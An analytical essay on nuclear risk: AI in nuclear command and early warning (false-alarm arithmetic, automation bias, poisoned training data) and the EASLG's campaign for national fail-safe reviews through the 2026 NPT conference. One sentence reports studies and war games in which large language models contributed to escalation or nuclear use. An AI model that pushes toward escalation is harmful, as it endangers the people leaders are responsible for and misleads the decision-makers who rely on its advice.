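Few experts doubt that states will use AI somewhere in their nuclear forces. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, gathered more than 60 people from government, industry and research. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they agreed that some components of nuclear command systems already include AI. They distinguished eight kinds of use, ranging from research and maintenance to "force direction", which at its extreme would mean automatic launch. They thought using AI in research might be fairly safe, but using it to support leaders' decisions could pose extreme risks.

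The public evidence on early warning is thinner. Su and colleagues report that many nuclear-armed states have explored using AI for early warning, but they found nothing directly linking it to the warning systems states are building so they can launch before enemy missiles land. Still, having so little time to assess an attack makes AI tempting. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

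### Why most alarms are false

Warning systems failed seriously long before modern AI. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had little time to decide but correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. Su and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the danger of immature or poorly tested systems.

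Petrov had the odds on his side, because even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a system examines a million suspicious events, such as test launches and sensor faults, and that one of them is a real attack. The system recognises 99.9% of real attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. It will almost certainly catch the attack, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

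(0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand. A leader who heard only that the system was "99.9% accurate" might well conclude that an attack was 99.9% certain.

If the detector raised only a tenth as many false alarms, the chance that an alarm was real would still be only about one in a hundred. Adding a second detector of the original quality helps much more, provided their errors are independent. If both raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about one in two.

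A crisis also raises the odds that an alarm is real. If one suspicious event in a thousand were a real attack, a single alarm from the original detector would be right half the time. So leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm when they already have good reason to expect an attack.

This arithmetic applies to any detector, with or without AI, but AI may add errors that are hard to see and that several systems share. There have been few nuclear crises and no large nuclear attack, so developers have very little real data for training a model. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative study based on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers would need synthetic data, meaning artificial examples of attacks. They suggest combining the outputs of several distinct models by vote. But if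 all the models were trained on the same synthetic data, they might all make the same mistake, and voting would add little.

An adversary could also corrupt the training data. Su and colleagues warn that operators might not notice, because it is often hard to tell how a model reached its answer. They also cite studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contributed to escalation or nuclear use. These results give some idea of what a model might advise, but not of whether a government would follow that advice.

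### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The evidence that leaders would trust AI too much is mostly expert opinion. Shaw and colleagues began with a concern raised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scientific advisers: keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, since new technologies can undermine the information that person relies on. Several of the experts they interviewed had similar fears, which the study summarizes as "good decisions based on bad information". One pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a briefing so detailed and polished that a president might assume the staff had already thought it through. Another worried about faked audio or video of people the leader trusts.

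These worries are sensible, but the study supports the group less strongly than it may seem to. The doubt about the human in the loop came before the interviews, so the 32 experts did not reach it as a conclusion. Shaw and colleagues also present the experts' answers as a range of views, not a consensus. The study is hardly independent of the EASLG, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsors the group and two of the study's five authors, Douglas Shaw and Patricia Jaworek, had signed the group's 2025 statement.

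Su and colleagues call the same problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically and mistake them for one's own judgement. Researchers cannot test how it would affect a president who believes that missiles are coming. Petrov's case is some comfort, but he could at least suspect that the system he distrusted was flawed. A leader who had used reliable AI every day for years might find it much harder to doubt.

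### Whether AI could give leaders more time

The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed also made the best case for AI, often mentioning better warning as an opportunity. AI could combine data from many more sensors than people can follow, notice patterns that they miss, and reduce both false alarms and uncertainty about an adversary's intentions.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. In the earlier example of a missile from a nearby submarine, the president had at most five minutes to think. AI that saved two minutes of analysis would raise that maximum to seven.

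The president benefits from those minutes only if the government doesn't use them to act sooner. A panellist at the FAS meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make states act with more restraint. FAS contrasts this with the US Defense Department's "AI-First" strategy, which treats military AI as a race. A government that sees military AI as a race may well use the time it saves to respond faster.

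AI could shorten decision time even if no state used it in a warning system. Su and colleagues describe fears, including in China and Russia, that AI will help an enemy find missile launchers and submarines that now survive by hiding. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would be under more pressure to launch on warning. The EASLG mentioned neither this danger nor the possible benefits.

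On balance, the group's conclusion is most convincing for AI that advises leaders, because a polished recommendation can mislead them and they can do without it. The conclusion is much less certain for early warning, where AI that had passed rigorous tests and served as one check among several might well prevent more false alarms than it caused.

AI also affects the risk of cyberattacks, an older concern of the group's. FAS recommends using AI to find weaknesses in software so that defenders can repair them, but attackers can also use it to find them. Su and colleagues expect AI to make cyber operations against nuclear command more powerful, though it is hard to tell from public evidence how much more. A model's success in attacking a simulated company network would be a reason for concern, but it would not show that anyone could break into nuclear command. Nuclear systems may have no connection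 to the internet and may run on equipment that outsiders have never seen.

### What governments have promised

The EASLG did not estimate the probability of any of these dangers. It cited no incident or study showing how large they are, though it referred readers to its founders' 2013 report and, in 2026, to summaries of talks with nuclear-armed states. The group could at least have said which uses of AI worried it most, even if nobody could honestly put a number on the risk.

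More surprisingly, the group never asked governments, in any of its statements that mention AI, to pledge human control over nuclear weapons. It is very unlikely to have objected to declarations in principle, since it had campaigned for years for the declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won.

Some governments made such a commitment anyway. The table shows where each nuclear-armed state stood in October 2025, according to Su and colleagues.

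| State | Public position on human control |
|---|---|
| United States | Promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use; affirmed human control with China in 2024 |
| China | Affirmed human control with the United States in 2024 |
| France and the United Kingdom | Submitted a joint paper on responsible practices with the United States in 2022; endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that calls for human control |
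| Pakistan | Endorsed the same blueprint, as did the United States |
| Russia | No clear official position, though the commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" |
| India, Israel and North Korea | No clear official position |

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement matters because the United States and China are on opposite sides of the main political divide over AI, but it covers only that decision. The American promise of 2022 is broader because it also covers actions that inform a president's decision. Taken literally, "informing" could include early warning and intelligence analysis, the areas that worried the EASLG in 2026. No government has fully spelled out which actions its commitment covers.

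Su and colleagues find no agreement on what "in the loop", "on the loop" or "human control" require in practice. They quote the researchers Saltini and Pan, who think that without benchmarks, commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Officials from some states without nuclear weapons object instead that a pledge of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to leave the principle out of a wider declaration on military AI in 2023.

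Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a more achievable goal, since no state is thought to operate one yet. A ban would address the group's 2021 fear of a machine acting without people, but it would not stop a president from ordering a launch because an AI system had falsely reported an attack.

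## Its proposal for national fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons

Since June 2021, the EASLG has urged nuclear-armed states to review their own weapons, command systems and early warning systems for dangerous faults. These fail-safe reviews are meant to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and a government can carry one out without its rivals' agreement.

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, where it describes a device that ends up harmless when it breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces its nuclear use to a US Air Force memorandum of March 1958. Bombers on alert could take off on a warning, but they would not go on to their targets without a specific order. If the radio broke, they would turn back.

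### Accident, mistake and unauthorised use

Accidental use is a launch or detonation that nobody intended, such as when a plane carrying a bomb crashes and the bomb explodes, or when an electrical fault launches a missile. Unauthorised use is deliberate, but the person responsible has no right to order it. That person could be a rebellious officer or a hacker who forges a launch order. Mistaken use occurs when the president responds to an attack that never happened. It is the hardest to prevent because every device and every officer may work exactly as intended.

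Most familiar safeguards deal with accidents and unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples: switches that prevent detonation even if other safety steps fail, electronic locks that need a code, and the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch a weapon alone. None of these would stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch.

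Some of the proposed measures are more political. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) includes a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, limits on the president's sole authority to order their use, and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. A government may let outsiders review the locks on its weapons but not its nuclear doctrine.

### Why safety can cost reliability

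Nuclear forces must never fire without a valid order, but safeguards that prevent this can also stop them from carrying out a valid order, which deterrence requires them always to do.

The two-person rule shows how, with some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an officer would try to fire without an order, and a 1 in 100 chance that the same officer would be unable or unwilling to carry out a valid one. If two officers must act together, and their failings are independent, the chances become:

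- Unauthorised launch: 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million
- Failure to carry out a valid order: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 1 in 50

The rule makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely, but it nearly doubles the risk that a valid order fails. If a third officer is on duty and any two of the three can act, the chance of an unauthorised launch is about 3 in a million and the chance that a valid order fails is about 3 in 10,000, both far lower than with a single officer. Some arrangements can therefore reduce both risks, and finding them is a good reason to hold a review. However, the calculation no longer holds if the same forged order or false alarm deceives all three officers.

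Coded locks raise the same problem. If a submarine's crew must receive a code from headquarters before it can fire, a rebellious captain cannot start a war. But an enemy who destroys the headquarters may also leave the submarine unable to fire.

### The Kirkpatrick review

The group modelled its proposal on an American review that ran from 1990 to 1992. After Sam Nunn pressed for an advisory committee in the Senate, Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, set one up under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* describes the redacted version of the committee's final report, the only version the government has released.

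Cheney asked the committee to assess whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and ensure timely, reliable use when the president ordered it. The report calls this double requirement "assure/assure-against". The committee also had to look for ways to reduce the risk of war through accident, misinterpretation, miscalculation or terrorism. Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction, and five study groups examined policy, weapon systems, command and control, remote destruction and devices for controlling launches. To keep some independence, the committee took briefings from outside authorities, had people argue against its findings, and considered dissenting views.

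The released text discusses whether to put coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea and whether to fit missiles and other weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch. A study group considered five options for these devices. A president could use one to destroy a weapon launched by mistake, but an enemy who obtained the destruct signal could use it to defeat a genuine retaliation.

The committee also recommended stricter personnel standards, multilateral crisis communications, and talks with Russia, including on a shared lexicon of command-and-control terms. A paragraph on China remains entirely classified.

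Andreasen says the review led to more than 50 steps, but the public can confirm very few of them. There is good evidence that the Pentagon added coded locks to its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997, and at least one public statement that it clarified its procedures for emergency launch messages. What happened to the destruct devices is unknown. The locks are still a substantial result, and they took about five years, across two presidencies.

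### The review that Congress ordered

In December 2021 Congress required a second review, in section 1644 of the defence authorisation act for 2022. The defence secretary had to arrange an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear systems, in a similar manner to Kirkpatrick's. Congress cited new threats in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains". The Biden administration confirmed in October 2022 that the study would cover the weapons, their command and communications, and the systems that detect and assess an attack, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The Initiative had campaigned for such a review since early 2020 and says it worked with Congress on the mandate.

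The reviewers finished their work between the end of October 2024 and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that nobody had yet briefed Congress, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative has since reported that Congress received a briefing.

None of the American review's findings are public, and it is not known whether the reviewers examined AI. The review covered early warning, where AI might matter most, but the passage of section 1644 on new threats does not mention AI. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for "a new generation of AI-informed" reviews in all countries with nuclear weapons, which might mean that the American reviewers had neglected AI, or only that the technology had advanced since 2024. Berghofer found no public statement from the Trump administration about the review or about plans to act on it. In October 2025 the Initiative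 was still planning to press the government to implement the findings.

### How the group's request changed

Nunn first proposed reviews by all nuclear-armed states in March 2020, according to a chronology from the European Leadership Network. In June 2021 the EASLG took up the idea and asked states to commit to internal reviews of their command systems. It made these reviews the main subject of its February 2023 statement, which began by crediting humanity's survival since 1945 partly to "good luck, and divine providence". The American review had just begun, and the group wanted the other nuclear-weapon states to conduct their own. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states could then share results in the P5 process, their regular forum for talks, and perhaps negotiate joint measures.

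Over the next two years the campaign began holding workshops with individual countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the group's 2025 statement among its resources on fail-safe reviews. According to the organization, Nunn promoted such reviews to about 80 diplomats and experts in New York in October 2025.

The joint statement of February 2026 had much broader support. The EASLG and the Nuclear Threat Initiative issued it with the European Leadership Network, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that 75 senior figures supported it. They included Jehangir Karamat, a former Pakistani army chief, and Amit Sharma, a former head of India's nuclear forces, who rarely sign the same statement.

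The request had become weaker. The signatories of the EASLG text asked states to strengthen their safeguards and wrote only that this "could include" internal reviews. They no longer suggested that the five share their results. Some governments had by then said they did not want a new review, which probably explains part of the change.

### The case for acting alone

The signatories argued that better safeguards need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". This is the proposal's main attraction at a time when rivals barely talk. A state may fear that cutting its warheads alone would leave it weaker, so it wants its rivals to cut theirs and inspectors to check. Repairing a faulty lock on a weapon, however, makes a state safer whatever its rivals do, so no state gains by cheating. The repair also makes the rivals safer, since they might have been the target.

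The argument is convincing for repairs that leave the forces just as ready to fire, but weaker for measures that slow them down. A government that takes its missiles off alert to avoid a hasty mistake may worry about a rival that has not, and then it will want an agreement after all. Longer decision time, the group's main goal, often depends on measures that slow the forces down.

It also seems odd that governments need so much urging to do something in their own interest. American participants in the Pakistani workshop gave a plausible explanation. Serving officials focus on their daily duties and often know only one part of the system, such as a single armed service or laboratory, so they can miss problems where the parts meet. The Americans recommended using retired officials and outside experts, and promising not to punish staff for reporting faults.

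### What governments and experts replied

The networks held workshops with participants from China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Most public information about the workshops comes from summaries that the participants agreed on and the sponsors published, so it may make the meetings sound more harmonious than they were.

Britain had already indicated its position in March 2023, when Des Browne, one of the group's co-conveners, asked in the House of Lords whether it would hold a review like the American one. Baroness Goldie, answering for the government, said that Britain already had a "very robust system" (Hansard, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). The government also promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI.

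In London in October 2024, British officials opposed an American-style independent review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* sets out their reasons. Britain has one nuclear weapon system, while the United States has many. Britain also has a standing in-house body that reviews the system continuously, and the United States checks Britain's arrangements every year under a 1958 treaty. The officials conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but thought this might be redundant. They were more open to telling Parliament about the process, which ministers could not do at the time.

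French officials, meeting in Paris two days earlier, were similarly confident and saw no immediate need for an independent review. They pointed to the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, a set of rules in France's defence code that separates the people who would carry out a nuclear order from those who guard the weapons. Some of the checking is done by a special gendarmerie unit that does not answer to the military chief of staff. Parliament can also question those in charge, and the officials were surprised to learn that this was unusual elsewhere, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025).

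The Chinese meetings went further than the others. After a first workshop in 2024, current and former Chinese officials and experts met an American and Asian delegation again in Beijing in October 2025. The participants expressed strong interest in using the P5 process and agreed to work towards a joint statement by China and the United States or by all five states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* mentions plans for a third meeting around October 2026 and an invitation to an arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry. However, China had not agreed to hold a review, and the organisers were still promising to promote one.

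The term "fail-safe" has no easy equivalent in Chinese, French or Russian, so Berghofer suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states begin with a glossary. British officials saw some merit in the idea.

### Objections

Pakistani participants raised the most serious objection in an online workshop in March 2025. They asked how a state that keeps its results secret can prove to others that it has held a review at all. They thought that only bilateral or multilateral measures would be credible. Sharing the results is also risky, because a rival might exploit the weaknesses they reveal instead of helping to remove them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the Americans replied that each government could decide for itself what to disclose.

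The point largely stands despite that reply. Secret reviews are still worth having, because a better lock on Pakistan's weapons protects India even if India never hears of it. But they cannot reassure a rival that keeps its own missiles on alert out of fear. France's published rules suggest a partial remedy, since a state can say who checks its weapons without revealing what they found.

A review could also become an argument for new weapons spending. Reviewers who must consider reliability as well may well conclude that old systems need replacing, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative itself wanted the American review to include "capital" recommendations. States without nuclear weapons also fear that the nuclear powers will offer risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer calls this concern "not unfounded" but argues that risk reduction and disarmament are complementary, and that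 states should have to explain how they keep their arsenals safe in the meantime. Her argument is reasonable, but she also proposes that Britain publicise its safeguards as part of a government campaign to build support for its deterrent, which is close to what sceptics expect to happen.

States can also relabel their existing routines as a review, and Britain and France came close to doing so. The EASLG makes this easy by asking for "internal" reviews, whereas the Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for independent ones. Continuous checks by specialists may find more problems than a single outside study every 30 years would, and Britain's annual American inspection is a form of outside scrutiny. But outsiders can't tell how well these checks work. The summaries' conclusion that both countries appear to have "a very good story to tell" is generous, given how much information is secret.

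The European Leadership Network set out to inform officials in Moscow as well as London and Paris, but the list of workshops does not include Russia, Israel or North Korea. Russia could review its forces without attending a workshop, and may already do so, but a campaign against accidental nuclear war has a large gap if it cannot reach a country with one of the two biggest arsenals. The Beijing participants discussed holding a workshop in 2026 or 2027 for experts from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia. They also suggested that whichever side had the better relationship with a particular nuclear-armed state should approach it, which might make China better placed to approach Russia than any Western member of the EASLG.

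### The 2026 review conference

In February 2026 the signatories' one immediate request was that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures, in connection with that spring's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. They saw it as reinforcing the five leaders' statement of January 2022. Britain had chaired the P5 process since September 2025, and its officials had been sceptical about raising fail-safe measures there.

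There is no public sign that the five made the statement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports only a narrower statement on 21 May, in which the United States, France and Britain called for multilateral talks and "concrete risk reduction measures". The Nuclear Threat Initiative also does not list a five-power statement among its campaign's results.

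The conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

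Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together in New York to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which was not the cooperation the EASLG had hoped for. The first version had also referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to the danger of interference in command and control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version dropped both references but kept some voluntary measures against miscalculation and the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won. The next review conference is in 2031. The Beijing participants had allowed for a delay, agreeing that a meaningful statement mattered more than having one ready for the conference.
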